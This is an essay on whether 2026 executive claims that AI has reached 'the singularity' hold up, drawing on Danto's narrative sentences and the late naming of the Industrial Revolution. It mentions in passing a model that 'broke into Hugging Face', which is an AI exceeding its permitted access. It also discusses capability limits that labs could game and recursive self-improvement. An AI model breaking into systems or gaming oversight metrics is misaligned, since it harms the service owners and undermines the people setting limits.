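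The executives can reply that "singularity" has never had one meaning. Kurzweil described it as a future period in 2005, so Hassabis was not the first to use the word that way. But Kurzweil's period is much more extreme than anything visible in 2026, and he dated it to 2045, about nineteen years later than Altman does. The complaint is fair against anyone who uses the mild meaning but keeps the dramatic language of the strong one. "Past the event horizon" suggests an irreversible event, which is a much stronger claim than "impressive but manageable".

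The psychologist Gary Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that the world of July 2026 meets none of them. People have not merged with AI through brain implants. Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people could still switch the systems off. And AI is far from matching the best humans at everything. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks he had said a true AGI should manage, which include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

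Parts of this soon became outdated. Within four months, Levent Alpöge and Claude had found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is arguably as significant as a discovery of Nobel quality. Marcus's point about the off switch is true but settles little, since he also thinks greed stops people from using it. According to Shivam, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking governments to prepare ways to slow development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no company was willing to stop on its own. If people could stop a technology but nobody does, it may in practice be past a point of no return.

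Marcus's objection that the claim can't be refuted is stronger. If both an ordinary present and a dramatic one fit the claim, nothing anyone sees today can count against it. Hassabis is less open to this objection than the others because his forecast has a date. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, he was wrong about the foothills. Marcus calls "foothills" the safer word, but he also doubts that our descendants will identify a single moment as the singularity. That puts him closer to Altman on continuity than his title suggests.

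### Do current systems improve themselves?

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, dispute the claim itself. They write that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A smarter model requires a new training run, with fresh data, tens of thousands of chips and people to start it. Agents can write better software to run around a model, but Riemer and Peter regard this as one step in a process that people direct.

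Critics are right that current models do not edit their own weights, but the intelligence-explosion argument does not require this. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine, and a model with fixed weights could do the same by helping to build its successor. Improvement would then happen from one generation to the next, so the question is how much of the work between generations still depends on people. As of late 2026, people still chose most of the research questions. In a 2025 essay, Altman cautiously called the process "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

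Release dates roughly indicate how fast model generations follow one another. According to Forbes figures cited by Shivam, Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model and 73 to the one after. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued, infinitely many releases would have fitted into the following seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026. The dates therefore fit a loop that sped up sharply and then reached a minimum time per cycle, though companies also choose release dates and version numbers for commercial reasons.

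Riemer and Peter would not accept even a fully automated loop as proof that machines surpass people, because they see no single scale of intelligence on which to compare the two. This objection to claims of general superiority does not rule out a loop that depends only on skill at AI research.

### Do the speakers profit?

The people who announce the singularity also sell AI. Faisal Hoque points out in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that Altman declares the singularity while his company sells access to it, and that Hassabis says people are in its foothills while Google builds the technology. According to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*, OpenAI was preparing to go public when Altman spoke in July. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* had made a similar point about Altman's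 2025 essay, whose title suggests that superintelligence will be big but manageable.

A commercial interest is a good reason to discount claims that nobody else can check, such as claims about what unreleased models can do. It does not show that the forecast is false, and it is a poor predictor of what executives say. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, profits from AI as much as anyone, yet according to The Week he dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". Shivam reports that earlier in the year Huang had said AGI had effectively arrived. Russell and Bostrom, who have no AI products to sell, gave more cautious answers than Altman, but the author James Barrat, a long-standing critic of the industry, agreed with Altman.

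This commercial interest bears most directly on the claim that people will adjust. A company facing regulation benefits if the public expects a transformation large enough to invest in but mild enough to leave unregulated. Readers therefore have more reason to be wary of "gentle" than of "singularity", because a promise that everyone will cope is a more obvious sales pitch than a warning that one's own product is dangerous.

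### Looking back from three futures

Hassabis's sentence about the foothills describes 2026 in terms of what comes after it. The philosopher Arthur Danto thought such sentences were typical of historical writing. Nobody can tell whether Hassabis's sentence is true without knowing the future, but one can ask which futures would make it true.

Suppose first that progress stops in 2028. Over the next decade, that year's models spread through offices, hospitals and schools, and life improves, but no model becomes much more capable. People in 2036 would have no singularity to name. Altman and Musk would have been wrong to say it had begun, although 2026 would have been the same as if progress had continued. A defender could always answer that the foothills were longer than expected, so without a date the claim could be defended indefinitely.

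Suppose that AI capability doubles every year until 2040, with no jump. This future best fits the hindsight view, and people in 2040 might well say that the singularity had come gradually. But capability in 2026 would be about one sixteen-thousandth of its 2040 level. On a graph drawn in 2040, the curve would look flat in 2026, and the foothills would be in the late 2030s. Historians could still date the beginning to 2026, but they could as easily choose 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which Hassabis thinks may have started the modern AI era.

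Finally, suppose that in 2029 a laboratory's systems go from being good researchers to superintelligence within weeks. Continuity and adjustment would both be false, and anyone still able to recognise the event would do so without hindsight. "Foothills" would suit this future, since a mountain can rise steeply from low hills. The phrase most closely linked with the gradual view therefore describes the runaway that Vinge imagined better than it describes one smooth curve.

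| Future | Continuity | Adjustment | Onset by 2026 | Late naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau in 2028 | True | True | False | Nothing to name |
| Steady acceleration to 2040 | True | Probably true for some years | True, but so are several earlier dates | Probably true |
| Jump within weeks in 2029 | False | True only until the jump | True only in the sense of a run-up | False, unless the laboratory kept it secret |

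In all three futures, 2026 could look just as it does now. Anyone who says "we are in the singularity" is therefore predicting one of them, and listeners should judge that prediction by the reasons for expecting it to come true.

### What depends on the name

Whether people call these years the singularity makes very little practical difference. The researchers' statement in July avoids the question. According to Shivam, they want governments to have mechanisms ready in case automated AI research starts to compound faster than institutions can track it. Governments could watch for this without agreeing on a name for the era, and a name chosen in thirty years would come too late to help them.

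The speed of the takeoff matters much more than its name, including for Altman's own approach to safety. Huxiu reports that he prefers to improve safety by releasing systems, reporting accidents and correcting mistakes, rather than trying to foresee everything in the laboratory. This can work when little changes in the time it takes to notice and fix a problem. In the invented slow takeoff, a regulator who needed two years to respond to a problem would see the economy grow 32% in that time if the problem appeared at the start of year 4, and more than triple if it appeared at the start of year 8.

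According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 that laboratories agree on measurable limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The scheme assumes that people can tell how far AI has advanced while the change is still under way, which the strict form of the hindsight view denies.

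They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a passage. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

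Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that falls steadily as models improve at prediction. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable and that laboratories could easily game it.

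Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning need not make a model better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its systems became much better at AI research, the ability that drives the loop.

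## How earlier eras got their names

Hassabis's remark about the foothills of the singularity is what Danto, in a 1962 article, called a narrative sentence, because it describes one event by referring to a later one. Danto's standard example was "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618". In May 1618 Protestant nobles in Prague threw three Catholic officials out of a castle window. People in the city could have known about it that evening, but nobody could have known that the war it started would last until 1648.

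Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about every event as it happens, even inside other people's minds, and writes it all down immediately. The Chronicler's entry for that day in 1618 could not mention a thirty-year war, and the entry for Isaac Newton's birth would record only that a baby was born. Danto, who described people as "temporally provincial with regard to the future", concluded that even a complete record of the present would be inadequate as history, because historians depend on narrative sentences.

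An Ideal Chronicler of 2026 could read every laboratory's private logs and see exactly how much research the agents do. The chronicler could record that Altman said in July that the singularity had arrived, but could not write "The singularity began in 2026", because that sentence is true only if something much larger follows. Altman may be right, just as a citizen of Prague might have guessed that thirty years of war would follow, but neither could know it at the time.

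*What did Danto show?*, a recent critique, accepts the thought experiment but denies that it matters much. Other fields have the same problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that when a population of animals splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. The problem also has little practical effect, because scientists already know they have to wait for confirmed explanations and keep investigating in the meantime.

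The critique also gives a different reason why people can miss an event's significance. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and did not notice the scratched rocks and ridges of debris that a glacier had left all around him. Unlike the people of Prague, who lacked a fact that did not yet exist, Darwin had the evidence in front of him but not the idea that would have made sense of it.

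People in 2026 could be ignorant in both ways. Whether today's progress leads to superintelligence is not yet settled, and nobody can settle it by inspecting a laboratory. The most important thing about these years may also be something nobody has a word for, in which case later historians will name the era after that and "the singularity" will look like a dated guess.

Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confused the properties of an event with its relations to other events. Being the start of a thirty-year war is a relation between a day in 1618 and the peace of 1648, so the Chronicler has missed nothing about the day itself. If that is correct, the facts about 2026 that governments need, such as how much AI research machines can do, are all available in principle now, and only the comparison with later years is missing.

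### Who named the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, so that revolution is the obvious test of the claim that great changes get their names late. Historians usually date the revolution from about 1760 to 1830.

The word "revolution" had to change its meaning before it could name an era. According to Katigbak, in *The mythic and etymological origins of “The Industrial Revolution”*, it had often suggested a return, as with the seasons or the tides, and the events of 1789 in France popularized its modern sense of a permanent break. Writers soon applied the word to machinery.

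| Year | Writer | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | Arthur Young, an English writer on farming | "A revolution is in the making" in woollen manufacture |
| 1789 | William Combe, a journalist | A new spinning machine portended "a considerable revolution" in British manufactures |
| 1812 | Robert Southey, a poet | A "moral revolution", caused chiefly by machinery |
| 1827 | *Le Moniteur Universel*, a Paris newspaper | "Grande Révolution Industrielle", in a headline about France |
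| 1829 | Thomas Carlyle, an essayist | "The Age of Machinery" |
| 1837 and 1839 | Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui in France, Natalis de Briavoinne in Belgium | The French form of "industrial revolution" |
| 1845 | Friedrich Engels | "Industrial revolution", as important for England as the political one for France |
| 1884 | Arnold Toynbee, an English historian | *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England* |

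Historians long credited Blanqui and Briavoinne with the term "Industrial Revolution," but Mokyr notes in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* that its origins go back further. It became popular only after Toynbee's lectures appeared in print, more than fifty years after the period is usually said to have ended. Some of this delay had nothing to do with hindsight, since Engels's book was in German and had no English edition until 1887.

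The French headline of 1827 used the name three years before the Industrial Revolution ended, by the usual dates. The name therefore existed before the era was over, but it took half a century to be generally adopted.

### What people noticed at the time

Some historians have inferred from this delay that people living through the Industrial Revolution did not notice it. Mokyr calls this "simply and patently false". In 1812 Southey complained of forty years of tremendous change, which he thought had harmed most people. The Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress in British manufacturing over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left before 1792 and returned would find the whole face of the country altered.

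These witnesses did not know whether the change would last. Britain was at war with France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815, and many people feared that the war had artificially inflated British industry. The slump after the peace seemed to prove them right. Some economists of the time also believed on theoretical grounds that progress had to be temporary. According to Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, people could look back over fifty years and see a lasting transformation only after trade recovered in the early 1820s.

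Danto's argument predicts this gap. Contemporaries knew about the cotton mills and steam engines, but not about the later events that would make those mills the start of a permanent change.

The quotations fit less well with the idea that people find great change ordinary while it is happening. Colquhoun was astonished and Southey was appalled, but both made a point of studying manufacturing or arguing about it. Mokyr attributes the subject's absence from Jane Austen's novels to geography, since she lived mostly in the south of England and the new industries were concentrated elsewhere. How ordinary those years felt probably depended a good deal on where people lived and what work they did.

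### The growth figures shrink

Economic historians once thought that British growth rose sharply at the start of the nineteenth century. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose 1962 estimates became standard, had adjusted national income for inflation with an unsuitable price index, which made growth in those decades look too fast. C. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts led the revision of these estimates.

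Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than the existing figures showed, so industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as people had assumed. Over seventy years, growth at 3% multiplies output about eightfold and growth at 2% about fourfold, so the slower rate needs a starting level twice as high to reach the same known final level.

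Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, sets the figures of the early 1980s beside current ones.

| Years | Yearly GDP growth, early-1980s figures | Yearly GDP growth, current figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% | 0.85% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1% | 1.48% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.62% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5% | 2.36% |

The older source gives a single figure for the first forty years, and its last period runs to 1860. Growth more than doubles at about 1800 in the old figures but rises slowly over most of a century in the new ones. Crafts and Harley's joint estimate of growth for 1801 to 1830 was 1.9%, and later research has lowered it further.

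Income per person grew more slowly still, because the population was rising fast. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimated its trend growth at 0.27% a year between 1707 and 1822, and 1.03% afterwards. At the earlier rate, income rises about 11% over a forty-year working life and takes more than 250 years to double, compared with 68 years at the later rate. Between 1663 and 1707, before the famous inventions, trend growth was 0.84% a year. Crafts and Mills chose these turning points by eye, guided by earlier historical work, so other dates would give somewhat different rates.

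Steam engines were the symbol of the age, but at first they barely affected national productivity. Crafts estimates that between 1760 and 1830 steam added 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), or about 1% over the seventy years. Yet in 1824 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, and other ministers supported a campaign for a statue in Westminster Abbey of James Watt, who had greatly improved the steam engine.

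People can be right to be astonished by an industry's growth even when national statistics correctly show a slow-growing economy. Suppose one industry makes up 5% of output and grows by 8% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Total growth is 1.35%, which hardly anyone would notice. After thirty years at constant prices, that industry has grown tenfold and makes up 28% of output, and total growth is about 3%. Visitors to its factories would have seen a revolution decades before it was apparent in national statistics.

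### Was the name a mistake?

Historians were attacking the name before the growth figures were revised down. Nef (1943) thought hardly any idea in economic history was more misleading than one that traced the problems of modern civilisation to England between 1760 and 1832. In "The Industrial Revolution: A Misnomer" (1982), the economic historian Rondo Cameron called the name grossly misleading, partly because innovation in machinery had been slow and continuous through two centuries. After the revision, the historian Jonathan Clark went further and wrote that his colleagues had been "chasing a shadow".

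Mokyr argues that "the Industrial Revolution" is a name later historians found convenient for a series of events, not a thing anyone should look for. The name is useful because people understand roughly what it refers to. No test could decide whether there was really a revolution, because national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster, and each is a legitimate measure.

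He also argues that almost any economic variable changed much faster between 1760 and 1830 than at any time since the Black Death. Crafts and Mills's estimates contradict this for income per person, which had grown faster in the late seventeenth century. Mokyr's better argument is that earlier spells of growth had faded and this one did not. That can justify the word "revolution" even if growth started slowly, but only someone who knows what happened next can make that argument.

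If historians judged the present in the same way, they could still date the start of a singularity to 2026 even if progress that year looked gradual. An impressive burst of progress would count only if it continued.

### Eras named at once

Other eras were named as they began, or even before. A weekly called *Révolutions de Paris* began publication within days of the fall of the Bastille in July 1789. Newspapers and magazines were writing about an "atomic age" within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The phrase "space age" was already in print in the 1940s, and the press adopted it as soon as the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

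| Era | Usual start | Name in use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Ages | About 500 | 1688 | About 1,200 years |
| Industrial Revolution | About 1760 | 1827 in French, standard in English after 1884 | 67 to 124 years |
| French Revolution | 1789 | 1789 | Days |
| Atomic age | 1945 | 1945 | Weeks at most |
| Space age | 1957 | 1940s | None |

Eras that were named quickly began with a single event that many people heard about at the same time. Their names also referred to something that already existed, such as a bomb, a satellite or a fallen government. "Middle Ages", by contrast, defines a period by what came before and after it, so nobody living in the year 1000 could have known that the name would apply to them.

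A name also catches on more easily if somebody gains from using it. Free traders in Britain celebrated the cotton industry as a triumph of open competition, while reformers condemned its factories. Hardy shows that both sides had reasons to describe a sudden transformation. Their accounts drew attention away from the slower growth of manufacturing in earlier centuries.

An early name can easily fail because it usually contains a forecast. In 1793 the French revolutionaries introduced a calendar that counted years from the founding of the republic in 1792, but Napoleon's government dropped it at the start of 1806. Historians prefer "Industrial Revolution" to Carlyle's "Age of Machinery", although both names describe the same changes and Carlyle was famous. The name "atomic age" partly failed. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter",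 but nuclear plants now supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and few people would call the present the atomic age.

Even an early name that lasts may come to mean something else. In the summer of 1789, "revolution" could refer only to what had happened so far, which did not include the execution of the king or the Terror.

The singularity has some features of each group. The word already exists, and both the companies that sell AI and the people who fear it have reasons to use it. But no single event has marked its beginning, and the name refers to an outcome that has not arrived. So if AI progresses gradually, people will probably announce the singularity early and then argue about it for a long time. A sudden jump that the public heard about would probably get its name at once.

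History gives only limited support to the idea that the singularity will be recognised in hindsight. Gradual changes are often named late because they are gradual, but this is not evidence that the singularity will be gradual.

### Has the singularity already happened?

Historians may even have named the singularity already and called it something else. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that it was the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the argument is better than that suggests. He went through the features that people expect of a singularity and found each of them in the past:

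- Technology grew exponentially, but in ways that not even geniuses could extrapolate.
- Human life, thought and social organisation changed profoundly and disorientingly.
- Old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion with machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people came into being, namely markets and bureaucracies, and kept expanding.

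The case for calling the Industrial Revolution a singularity is strong if the term means a period of very rapid change. Crafts and Mills put the trend growth of income per person at 0.03% a year before 1663, a rate at which income would take about 2,300 years to double. After 1822, doubling took 68 years. That growth looks slow from one decade to the next but abrupt on a scale of a thousand years. Hanson likewise counts the arrival of industry as one of only two great accelerations since people lived by foraging.

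The case is weaker if the singularity is a limit to prediction. Most centuries are hard to foresee from 170 years earlier, so the nineteenth century was not unusual in being hard to foresee from 1750. Not everyone at the end of that century thought the great change was over, either. Henry Adams still expected the steepest part of his curve to come.

If the singularity is a runaway event, Shalizi's candidate, the Industrial Revolution, doesn't qualify, at least judging by British figures. Output per hour grew by about 2.1% a year between 1856 and 1873, but by only 1.1% a year over the next forty years. Growth slowed even though industrial technology was still helping engineers build better technology.

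Shalizi's candidate, the nineteenth century, also had no superhuman minds. He concedes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A defender could reply that a market sets millions of prices that no single person could work out. But markets and bureaucracies depend on human brains and cannot redesign them, and redesign is the step that matters to Good and Vinge. By Vinge's definition, then, the nineteenth century had no singularity. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, does not require superhuman minds, and by that standard Shalizi may well be right.

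If a singularity does not require superhuman minds, more events could qualify. The economic historian Brad DeLong took up Shalizi's idea but divided the transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. Reason's *The Telegraph Was America's First Singularity* applies the term to a single invention. *Vico's Singularity* is more cautious and treats today's debates as footnotes to the perplexity that the Industrial Revolution caused.

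This is a problem for anyone who uses the mild sense of the word to say that the singularity has just begun. A definition loose enough to cover 2026, with its ordinary daily life and modest economic growth, also covers 1830. Altman could answer that AI is spreading faster than steam did, or that machines now help design their successors. Those are good reasons for treating the present as different, but people can check both without waiting for historians.
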